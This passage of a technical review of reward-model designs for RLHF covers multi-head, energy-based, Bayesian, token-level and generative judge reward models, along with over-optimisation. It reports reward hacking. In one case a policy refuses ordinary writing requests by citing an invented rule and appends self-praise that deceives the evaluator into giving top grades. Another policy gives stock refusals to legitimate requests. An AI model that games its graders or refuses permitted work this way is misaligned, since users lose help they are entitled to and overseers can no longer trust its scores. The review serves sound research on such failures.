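Parallel outputs therefore improve trained policies, but the full method's results overstate the gain. The policy trained with the full method had extra training to recognise risky images before reinforcement learning, and Wen and colleagues do not state whether the other two policies had it too. The last row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper that left this training out. Without it, the parallel design still does better than the other two on most measures, but its lead on SPA-VL harmlessness shrinks from about 40 points to 5.

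The single design's policy learned to give stock refusals to dangerous and legitimate requests alike, which explains how it could resist more attacks than the untrained model while losing almost every comparison on helpfulness. Reward models with one output do not normally fail this badly (InstructGPT used one), so the result probably reflects something particular to this reward model or training run. The sequential design's final network received only the two scores, without the prompt, so it could not easily learn to weight them differently for dangerous prompts. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the policies, which favours whichever reward model best matches GPT-4o's judgments. The comparison also covers only one vision-language model.

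Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for parallel outputs. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters, which adds up across the outputs:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{parallel}} = \mathcal{I}_{\text{single}} + \sum_{k} \mathcal{I}_k$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_k$ is the information from the labels for quality $k$. Under the proof's assumptions, more information means smaller errors in the estimated scores. The advantage comes from the additional labels, so a developer who has only overall preferences cannot expect it from adding heads. The proof also uses the errors in scores to put an upper bound on the errors in predicted preferences, and a design with a smaller upper bound does not necessarily have a smaller error.

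Another way to combine two scores is to maximise helpfulness while holding harm under a fixed limit. Wen and colleagues tried this with an existing algorithm, Safe RLHF-V, using their own reward models and the best of four limits. The policy's win rates on BeaverTails-V were 46.9% for helpfulness and 57.7% for harmlessness, below both parallel rows in the table.

### Scores with uncertainty

Lochab and Zhang's energy-based reward model estimates how plausible each possible score is for a given answer. It leaves an existing reward model unchanged and adds a small network $f$, about 3% of its size. This network takes the hidden state $e$ and a candidate score $r$, and outputs a high value if the two fit together. The values define a probability distribution over scores:

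$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{\exp f(e,r)}{Z(e)}, \qquad Z(e) = \int \exp f(e,r)\,dr$$

No dataset contains true scores, so Lochab and Zhang used the original reward model's scores instead. They first dropped the roughly 25% of pairs on which the model disagreed with the preference labels. For each remaining answer, they added a little noise to the original score. They then trained $f$ to distinguish this noisy score from 768 others drawn at random from a wide range around it. Training $f$ this way avoids computing $Z(e)$.

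To find the most plausible score for a new answer, the method starts from the original score and takes up to 50 small steps, each in the direction that raises $f$. If the original score is outside the range from −2 to 2, the method starts from a random point inside that range. In one example, where the prompt asked for a speech on why one gender is superior, the original reward model gave a refusal 7.10 and a compliant speech 10.59. The adjusted scores were 6.46 and 0.49, respectively.

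The distributions were wider for a set of easy chat questions, where many answers are acceptable, than for sets on safety, coding and harder instructions. But the policy receives only the most plausible score, not the spread around it, so predicting a distribution can improve training only by making that score better.

Lochab and Zhang did find a benefit in trained policies. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO against the 44-million-parameter reward model, with and without the addition, and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter reference evaluator. With the addition, the policy reached a higher peak, and over-optimisation still set in, but later. The advantage narrowed under the strongest KL penalty. Part of the advantage came from filtering the data, because a version trained on all the pairs did worse under the weaker penalties.

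The original reward model averaged only 55.1% accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, and the addition raised this to 56.2%. It raised the average of a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model from 93.1% to 93.4%, but Lochab and Zhang did not train a policy against that model, so the policy gain may not carry over to good reward models. The addition also roughly doubled the time needed to score the RewardBench test set, from 22 to 43 seconds.

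Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the linear layer itself. Their reward is

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top \Phi, \qquad \theta \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha_0,\beta_0), \quad \Phi \sim \text{Gamma}(\gamma_0,\delta_0)$$

This has the same form as the standard formula, with $\theta$ in place of the hidden state and $\Phi$ in place of the weights, but both are random and neither can be negative. Their distributions represent uncertainty about the answer and about the weights. Each entry of $\theta$ measures how strongly one learned factor is present in the answer, and the matching entry of $\Phi$ is that factor's worth. The Gamma distributions are priors, or starting assumptions, that favour values near zero, so that few factors count for any one answer and factors that mislead across the dataset lose their weight.

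The backbone's hidden state determines the distribution of $\theta$ for each answer. Training maximises the likelihood of the human preferences, minus a small penalty for moving away from the priors. Factors can only add to the reward, so the reward model has to represent a fault as the absence or weakness of something good.

The design appears to reduce the well-known bias toward longer answers. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for one with this design. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.5% to 72.5% for a small Gemma model trained on 40,000 pairs, but only from 93.1% to 93.6% when Duan and colleagues applied the method to a strong 8-billion-parameter model.

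Their evidence from trained policies is less clear. They used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter policies and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. The paper prints averages for the starting policies and rival reward models that do not match the eight scores behind them. These are the averages recalculated from those scores:

| Policy | Before PPO | PPO with what appears to be the standard Skywork reward model | PPO with the Bayesian reward model |
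|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B SFT | 62.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 |

The second policy shows no clear gain. Two benchmarks account for nearly all of the first policy's gain: TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%, and RACE, where it rose from 67% to 83%. Without them, its average rose from 73.5 to 74.1. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so the jump on TriviaQA may reflect a change in how the policy formats its answers.

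On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained Llama 3.1 policy's answer on 50% of prompts and the untrained policy's on 22%, with ties on the rest. Two human experts, who compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which policy wrote which, preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the untrained one 31%. The Bayesian reward model can evidently train a better policy, but neither comparison included a policy trained against a standard reward model, so they do not show that the output layer caused the improvement.

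A quantile reward model describes uncertainty more simply, by predicting several points of the score distribution, such as the values that the true score has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of falling below. The usual loss for the prediction $q_\tau$ of quantile $\tau$, given an observed score $s$, is

$$\ell_\tau(s, q_\tau) = \max\big(\tau(s-q_\tau),\; (\tau-1)(s-q_\tau)\big)$$

With $\tau$ at 0.1, predicting a point too high is penalized nine times as heavily as predicting a point too low, which pushes the prediction down to the 10th percentile. A developer could use a low quantile as the reward, so that answers with uncertain scores get less reward. Lochab and Zhang cite a 2024 reward model of this kind by Dorka, but mention only that its accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs fell, as their own model's did. This benchmark result doesn't measure how well a trained policy performs.

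### Scores for each token or segment

The third loss concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an answer earned its score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives the example of an answer that lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 in place of 8. GRPO with one score per answer gives every token the same credit, so it penalises the correct numbers along with the wrong one.

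PPO can do better because its value model $V$ predicts the final score from each unfinished answer. Suppose the prediction is 2 until the mistake and −1 just after it, and the final score is −0.5. PPO computes an advantage for each token, which says how much more or less likely the token should become. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the calculation. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the two extremes for token $k$ are

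$$\lambda = 1:\; A_k = r(x,y) - V(x,y_{<k}) \qquad\qquad \lambda = 0:\; A_k = V(x,y_{\le k}) - V(x,y_{<k})$$

with the final score replacing $V(x,y_{\le k})$ at the last token. At $\lambda = 1$, the wrong number and all the correct ones before it get −2.5, and only averaging over many answers separates them. At $\lambda = 0$, the correct numbers before the mistake get 0 and the wrong number gets −3. This is much more precise, but only if the value model is accurate.

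A reward model that scores every token can supply the same information directly. The reward for each token is the change in score when that token is added. These changes add up to the final score, apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt, so in theory the best policy stays the same and only the division of credit among tokens changes. Scores for single tokens tend to be noisy, and Nikulkov suggests adding them up over sentences or reasoning steps.

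Other token-level rewards do change the total. Nikulkov reports that Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark irrelevant or incorrect passages and found that rewards based on these marks made RLHF significantly more effective. Yin and colleagues (2025) rewarded segments of several tokens. Having people mark passages is expensive, so Nikulkov and others try to learn token scores from ordinary preference pairs.

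#### Temporally coherent reward modelling

The standard linear layer can already produce a score at every token of a decoder, but the Bradley-Terry loss trains only the last one. Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling, keeps the architecture and adds two terms to the loss for each answer. With $r_k$ for the score after token $k$, $K$ for the last token and $\text{sg}$ for a value that training treats as fixed, they are

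$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_{k+1}]\big)^2$$

The first term pulls every intermediate score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the next. An intermediate score cannot match the final score exactly, because the same opening can lead to good or bad endings. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean final score over all the ways the answer might continue, which is what a value model is supposed to predict. The two terms also have the same form as the two standard losses for training value models, Monte Carlo and temporal difference.

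The paper's results show that ordinary reward models need this extra training to work as value functions, although its title suggests that they already are. When Nikulkov cut both answers in each test pair in half, a standard reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 51.1% of pairs correctly, about chance. The new training raised this to 84.7%, while accuracy on whole answers barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%. Smaller models gained less, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rising from 52.3% to 57.6%. Even the trained scores only approximate value predictions. Their errors correlate with the scores, which would not happen if the scores were true averages. The averages also assume that answers continue as they do in the training data, but the policy's continuations change during RL.

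Nikulkov tested the idea in PPO with Llama 3.1 8B, using the new reward model as the value model too. InstructGPT had only initialized its value model from the reward model's weights. In one version, the value model was the reward model plus a small trainable low-rank update. In a comparison on 1,000 prompts, Gemini 3 Pro preferred the resulting policy on 33.7% and a standard PPO policy on 34.3%. In another version, a single frozen network served as both models. This cut peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, and the policy scored about as well on a separate reward model.

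The method therefore makes policies more efficient to train but does not improve their quality. The experiment also does not show whether token-level rewards help, because the policy's reward still came from the last token alone and PPO ran at $\lambda = 1$. The evidence that the intermediate scores locate mistakes comes from ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. A version trained on mathematics scored 44.9, slightly above the best earlier method that learns only from final answers (43.2) but far below a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for each step (78.3).

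#### Whether denser rewards are worth their cost

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested dense rewards in trained policies, but in mathematics, where a program checks the final answer. They calculated their main dense reward from sampled continuations instead of using a learned output layer. They cut each solution at five points, had the policy write four continuations from each cut, and used the share that reached the right answer as the value of the solution up to that cut. Each segment's reward was the change in this value, which they added to the usual GRPO credit for the whole answer.

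After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of generated tokens, the dense method allowed only 50 updates, compared with 584 for ordinary GRPO, and its policy was 14.3 points less accurate. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points less accurate.

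Most of that extra computation would disappear with a reward model like Nikulkov's, which scores every token in the same pass that scores the answer. Singh and colleagues came closer to testing this when they replaced the continuations with a learned critic, a linear model that predicts success from the policy's hidden states. When they rewarded each segment by the change in the critic's prediction, accuracy was 0.4 points below ordinary GRPO at equal tokens, which is within the margin of error. When they subtracted the prediction from the final reward, as PPO does at $\lambda = 1$, accuracy was 0.7 points above GRPO. Fitting the critic added about a quarter to training time, and at equal time the two versions were 1.2 and 0.7 points below GRPO. Token-level credit therefore brought little in this setting, even with this smaller overhead. It might bring more with long answers judged by a preference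 model, where a single score covers more text, but neither study tested that.

Dense rewards can also be over-optimised. In a separate experiment with a higher learning rate, Singh and colleagues varied the weight on the continuation-based reward. At low weights the policy stayed within 3 points of ordinary GRPO, but at the highest weight it lost 12.4 points, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Throughout the decline, the dense reward's updates pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of the update that would improve accuracy.

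## Reward models that write their verdicts

The output layers described so far replace the language model's unembedding layer. A generative reward model, often called a judge, keeps that layer and gives its verdict as text. It reads an instruction, the prompt and one or two answers. An answer-only judge writes the verdict immediately, while a reasoning judge writes an analysis first.

A judge can use abilities the language model already has, such as following instructions and reasoning step by step, and it can do more computation on hard cases. But the developer has to turn the judge's text into a numerical reward.

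### From text to a reward

The simplest verdict is a single token, A or B, naming the better of two answers. Training raises the probability of the correct token. An answer-only judge of this kind is more like a scalar reward model than it may appear. The unembedding layer is linear, so if $z$ is the backbone's final state and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the layer's weights for the two tokens, then

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (w_A - w_B)^\top z$$

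This has the same form as the scalar reward $w^\top z$, but the judge reads both answers together. Its output weights also come from pretraining, whereas a scalar reward model has to learn new ones.

One option is to use the probability of the verdict token as the reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe. The policy writes a reference answer by taking its most likely token at every step, and the judge compares each sampled answer with this reference. The reward is the probability that the judge prefers the sampled answer.

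This works less well when the judge reasons first. Once the analysis has concluded that A is better, the verdict token is almost certain, however close the decision was. Wang and colleagues found that, in a judge that reasons about one answer at a time, the probability of a positive verdict was below 0.1 in 42% of cases and above 0.9 in 46%. Many answers to the same prompt then get nearly the same reward. Since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it can turn reward differences of 0.01 into full-sized updates.

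A judge can also write a grade. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had judges grade single answers from 0 to 9. Whole-number grades would produce many ties, so the team used the expected grade as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k \, P(k \mid x,y)$$

A judge that puts 60% probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4.

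Developers may run each comparison in both orders to offset a judge's position bias. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) added up the two verdicts and discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. An unreadable verdict counted as zero, so some pairs stayed in based on a single verdict. The judge therefore influences which pairs the policy learns from, as well as how they are labelled.

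### How judges learn

An answer-only judge usually learns by supervised fine-tuning on correct verdicts. Preference data rarely include a written analysis to imitate, so reasoning judges can instead imitate a stronger model's reasoning, which is called distillation, or learn by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict.

Raychev and colleagues compared several ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge for creative writing. Its accuracy was 60.0% before training. Fine-tuning it on its own successful reasoning, a method called STaR, raised accuracy to 60.7%, and distillation from a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.7%. GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts raised it to 83.2%. They also added a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders, but it had almost no effect on training because it doubled every correct reward in a group, and GRPO's division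 by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling.

Liu and colleagues used distillation followed by GRPO. GRPO mostly fixed the output format, reducing the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Rewarding only the verdict has a weakness, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, point out. In mathematics, bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer by chance, but a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing. Training can therefore reinforce unreliable analysis. Their remedy is a second model, trained on human critiques, that lists the points a good analysis should cover and checks which ones the judge got right. If the analysis covers $m$ points correctly, misses $u$ and misstates $e$, its quality is

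$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

An analysis that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 0.67. The judge receives a reward of $1 + \lambda q$ for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on quality $q$. The second model is needed only in training. Judges trained this way were more accurate on seven reward model benchmarks than judges rewarded for the verdict alone.

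Whether scalar or generative reward models score higher on benchmarks seems to depend on their size. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models scored higher at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. But the comparison included other teams' scalar models, which were trained on different data.

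### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues tested whether the more accurate judge also trains the better policy. They used creative writing, where no program can check an answer. Their data came from LitBench, which pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and labels the one with more votes as better.

They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to pick the better story without reasoning. This reference evaluator matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs, on which they trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained an answer-only judge by supervised fine-tuning and a reasoning judge with GRPO.

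The team then used the judges to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters through online DPO. In this method, the policy repeatedly writes two new answers to a prompt, the judge picks one, and a DPO update makes that answer more likely relative to the other. The main runs lasted about 460 steps. The team took a snapshot of the policy every 10 steps and used the reference evaluator's comparisons to give each snapshot an Elo rating. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

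On a fixed test of story pairs, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Yet the answer-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
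| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals account for which comparisons the evaluator happened to make, but not for variation between training runs, because each setting had only one run per judge.

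A peak rating also partly reflects luck, because ratings can change sharply from one snapshot to the next. One policy, trained with an off-the-shelf judge, rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps. Averaging each run's five best snapshots reduces the effect of luck, and on that measure the answer-only judges still won in seven settings, by 107 points on average.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge shows over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the reference evaluator's rating fell from 803 to 501, while the rating based on the training judge's verdicts rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

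#### Judges larger than the policy

Increasing the size of answer-only judges continued to help even after they were larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best ratings was 1,467 with a judge of the same size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The gains stopped sooner with reasoning judges, where the average fell from 1,488 at 8 billion parameters to 1,437 at 14 billion.

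Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to the results from 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge format. For answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. For reasoning judges, the figures were 116 and 119. The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, so it describes these runs but is a weak basis for predicting others.

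The best way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the format. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1,645, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were swapped. With reasoning judges, the pair with the larger judge did better, reaching 1,488 compared with 1,402. All these pairs have the same total number of parameters, but those with reasoning judges use more compute because the judges generate far more text.

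The team also varied $\beta$, the strength of DPO's KL constraint. With an answer-only judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from below 400 to above 1,100. The weakest constraint they tried gave the best result, at least in runs of this length.

#### A less accurate checkpoint

The mismatch between accuracy and usefulness also appeared during the training of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its GRPO training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps trained a better policy than the one saved after 300 steps, even though its accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

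The team hypothesizes that because GRPO rewarded the judge only for its verdicts, the judge may have learned reasoning that worked on human stories but was less reliable on the policy's stories. The experiment also used fewer prompts to train the policies than the main one, 40,000 instead of 90,000.

#### Reasons for caution

The experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning because the answer-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning. Either the format or the training method could explain the difference. Raychev and colleagues describe the experiment as a comparison of two practical recipes.

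The reference evaluator is another concern because it was an answer-only Qwen3 model, fine-tuned in much the same way as the answer-only judges. If it shared preferences with them that the reasoning judges had lost, it would favour policies trained on those preferences. For example, fine-tuned judges might fall back on the original Qwen3 models' preferences on text unlike the Reddit stories. The team raises this possibility but did not test it.

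They used a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to compare the peak policies from two settings. It rated the answer-only policy better in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The answer-only policy won 17 of the 40 comparisons with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of the 40 with 14-billion-parameter judges.

The reference evaluator's ratings imply win rates of about 68% and 82% in these two settings. The second judge's rates were much lower, at 43% and 63%, and the upper ends of their intervals were 58% and 76%, so its verdicts evidently did not show as strong a preference. But the second judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model and used a different rubric, so its verdicts don't establish which policy writes better. No human readers compared the stories, many of which shared an opening line.

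This objection applies less to the mismatch between accuracy and usefulness, because the same evaluator labeled the fixed test and rated the policies. The judges that best reproduced its preferences on human stories usually did not train the policies it rated highest.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with reasoning judges were rated higher than those trained with answer-only judges. Their reference evaluator, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, graded answers to a broad mix of instructions. The team trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these graded answers. Answer-only judges learned to predict the grade, while reasoning judges learned to imitate the evaluator's reasoning and were then trained with GRPO. The team then used the judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, also with GRPO.

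Every answer-only judge, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to severe over-optimisation. Most policies eventually received the maximum grade of 9 from the judge used in training, while their grades from the reference evaluator fell. With larger judges, the reference evaluator's grades generally peaked higher and fell later. A KL penalty did not prevent this decline.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the evaluator's grades rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The team read the answers of a Llama 3.1 policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge and found that the policy had learned to deceive the evaluator. The policy refused a request for at least 350 words on the habits of successful people, citing an invented rule against writing essays. It then marked the end of its response and added a note praising the refusal. The evaluator accepted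 the invented rule and gave the answer a 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers the team inspected.

The strategy also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which GPT-4.1 judged, the same policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy that refuses ordinary requests can therefore get a high alignment score.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues helps reconcile the two studies. They trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, as Raychev and colleagues had done, and these judges led to the same over-optimisation as answer-only ones. At 4 billion parameters, the GRPO-only judge agreed with the evaluator almost as well as the judge that had also imitated the evaluator's reasoning (85.1 and 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the policies trained with the two judges turned out very differently.

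The team also gave scoring rubrics written by the evaluator to a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. Its agreement rose to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3. Policies trained with it still over-optimised, so agreement on a fixed test again did not predict the training outcome.

In both studies, the judges that did better worked like the evaluator. Answer-only judges did better under an answer-only evaluator, and judges that had imitated the evaluator's reasoning did better under an evaluator that reasons. This may be because a judge that closely resembles the evaluator misses the same errors. Neither study shows which format trains policies that people would prefer.

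More reasoning improved the evaluator's grades but took more compute. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote an average of 43 tokens, 200 tokens or 982 tokens of reasoning, and training with the judges that reasoned longest produced the highest-rated policies on average. During policy training, they used 32 GPUs to run the reasoning judges and another 32 to train the policy.

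### Scalar and generative reward models with the same policy

Wang and colleagues compared scalar and generative reward models by using each to train the same policy with GRPO. They trained both kinds of reward model on the same 40,500 preference examples, starting from the same Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. The generative models also learned from the human explanations that came with the preferences.

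In an initial test with 3-billion-parameter models, the judge ranked answers much more accurately than the scalar model, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers used the judge's verdict probabilities as rewards. They argue that a judge is good at comparing answers and that a single probability conveys this strength poorly. Their alternative, ranking-based reward construction, counts how many comparisons an answer wins.

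In one version, the judge compares all the answers in a group with one another, and each answer's reward is its number of wins times a constant. In the other, the judge compares each answer with a fixed set of anchor answers that the starting policy generated before training. With eight anchors and a constant of 0.1, an answer that beats seven anchors gets a reward of 0.7, and one that beats two gets 0.2. Combining several coarse verdicts places each answer on a scale, so close decisions no longer need a finely graded probability.

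Comparisons within a group can contradict one another. For example, the judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The method can handle this by sampling each verdict several times and looking for the ranking that agrees with the most votes. An exact search takes a lot of computation, so the method instead accepts preferences in order of vote margin, largest first, and discards any that would create a cycle. Leaving out this step lowered the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.6 points with 3-billion-parameter judges and 1.9 points with 8-billion-parameter ones.

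The following results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy that reasons before answering, trained with reward models of the same size. The first two columns are win rates against GPT-4 answers, with GPT-5 as the final judge.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
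| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Judge, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Judge, wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Judge, wins against anchors, majority of 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Replacing the scalar model with a judge made little difference when the reward was a probability. The policy gained 2.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.5 on WildBench. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.7 points. Changing how the judge's verdicts became rewards had a larger effect, with gains of 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.8 on WildBench when the judge used anchors.

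The methods ranked in the same order for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained with 3-billion-parameter reward models. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.8% with the scalar model, 30.9% with verdict probabilities and 34.5% with anchors. More computation does not seem to explain the gains. When Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls to a 3-billion-parameter judge as the ranking methods used, the Llama policy reached at most 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for wins against anchors.

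The experiment does not show whether judges are better than scalar models when both use rankings. A scalar model could also score the anchors and reward each answer for the number it beats, but the team did not try this. The judges also had the advantage of the human explanations. The results do show that a judge can train a better policy than a standard scalar model, and that much of the improvement depends on how the developer converts the judge's verdicts into rewards.

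As the policy improves over a long training run, more of its answers may beat every fixed anchor and earn the same reward, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. Writing new anchors with the current policy would avoid this, but the same answer could then earn less later in training only because the anchors had improved. Wang and colleagues chose fixed anchors for this reason.

Comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare the answers with each other, so anchors reduce the count only for larger groups or smaller anchor sets. The anchor runs were still faster, so something other than the number of comparisons must explain the times in the table. With a judge that writes 982 tokens of reasoning per comparison, 64 comparisons would take about 63,000 tokens for every prompt. Liu and colleagues also rewarded answers for wins within their group,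 and found that training took about six times as long as with a judge that graded each answer separately.

### Reasoning only when needed

A judge can use less compute by skipping its reasoning when the choice is easy. Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a single model that can judge with or without written reasoning. Its first token is A or B, which takes one pass through the network, like a scalar score. If the model's confidence is low, the system appends the word "tie", which prompts the model to write out its reasoning and then give a final verdict.

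In the first stage of training, the model learns the fast verdict through the Bradley-Terry loss, with the log probabilities of the tokens A and B in place of scalar scores. An additional loss term pushes all the probability onto those two tokens. In the second stage, it learns through GRPO to reason after the word "tie", with a reward for correct verdicts.

The system uses two measures of confidence to decide whether the model should reason. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The second falls as the most likely token other than A and B gains probability, which suggests that the model is uncertain about the task itself. The system triggers reasoning only when each measure is below its average on training pairs that the model judged correctly.

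With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fast verdicts were 80.3% accurate on RM-Bench and verdicts with reasoning were 88.2% accurate. A system that combined the two, using reasoning only in some cases, reached 87.9% and generated 22% fewer tokens than reasoning every time. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, the combined system was 73.0% accurate, slightly above the 72.4% for reasoning every time, but it generated only 6% fewer tokens. Across three benchmarks, reasoning could have corrected 1,523 of the fast verdicts' errors, and the system used reasoning in 1,459 of those cases.

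Wu and colleagues did not train a policy with the hybrid, so its effect on reinforcement learning is unknown. The savings might be smaller there, because a policy's answers to the same prompt are often similar and the judge would be unsure more often. Verdict probabilities would also be awkward as rewards, because a fast verdict can give a moderate probability such as 0.7, while a verdict after reasoning will usually be close to 0 or 1. Two equally good answers could therefore earn different rewards depending on whether the model reasoned first. Counting wins against anchors would avoid this, since it uses only the verdict.

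## The size of the reward model and over-optimisation

A larger reward model takes more compute to run but is more accurate. It may also let the policy train for longer before over-optimisation sets in, when the policy's score rises while its answers get worse. Developers had often seen this pattern, but Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully, in 2022.

### How true quality rises and falls

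Gao and colleagues used their 6-billion-parameter reference evaluator to label 90,000 comparisons, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those comparisons. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using PPO and, separately, best-of-N. They left out the KL penalty in PPO because it had widened the gap between the reward model's score and the evaluator's in their tests.

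One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers, but a sentence about tornadoes as the best of 100. It scored the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the evaluator scored them −0.34 and 0.48. Results for single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 samples, an answer about potholes scored well with both the reward model and the evaluator. Averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

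The curves are functions of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When a small change to the policy doubles in size, the reward changes about twice as much but the KL divergence grows about fourfold, so $d$ is the more natural scale. The fitted formulas are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $R$ is the evaluator's average score, counted from 0 for the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the improvement fades. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, for which earlier formulas use the same letter.

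Under RL, quality peaks where the slope $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$ is zero. This gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

Because $\beta$ sits inside an exponent, small changes in it move the peak a long way. The following example uses invented numbers, with $\alpha$ at 1:

| $\beta$ | $d$ at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | True reward at the peak | True reward at $d = 10.3$ |
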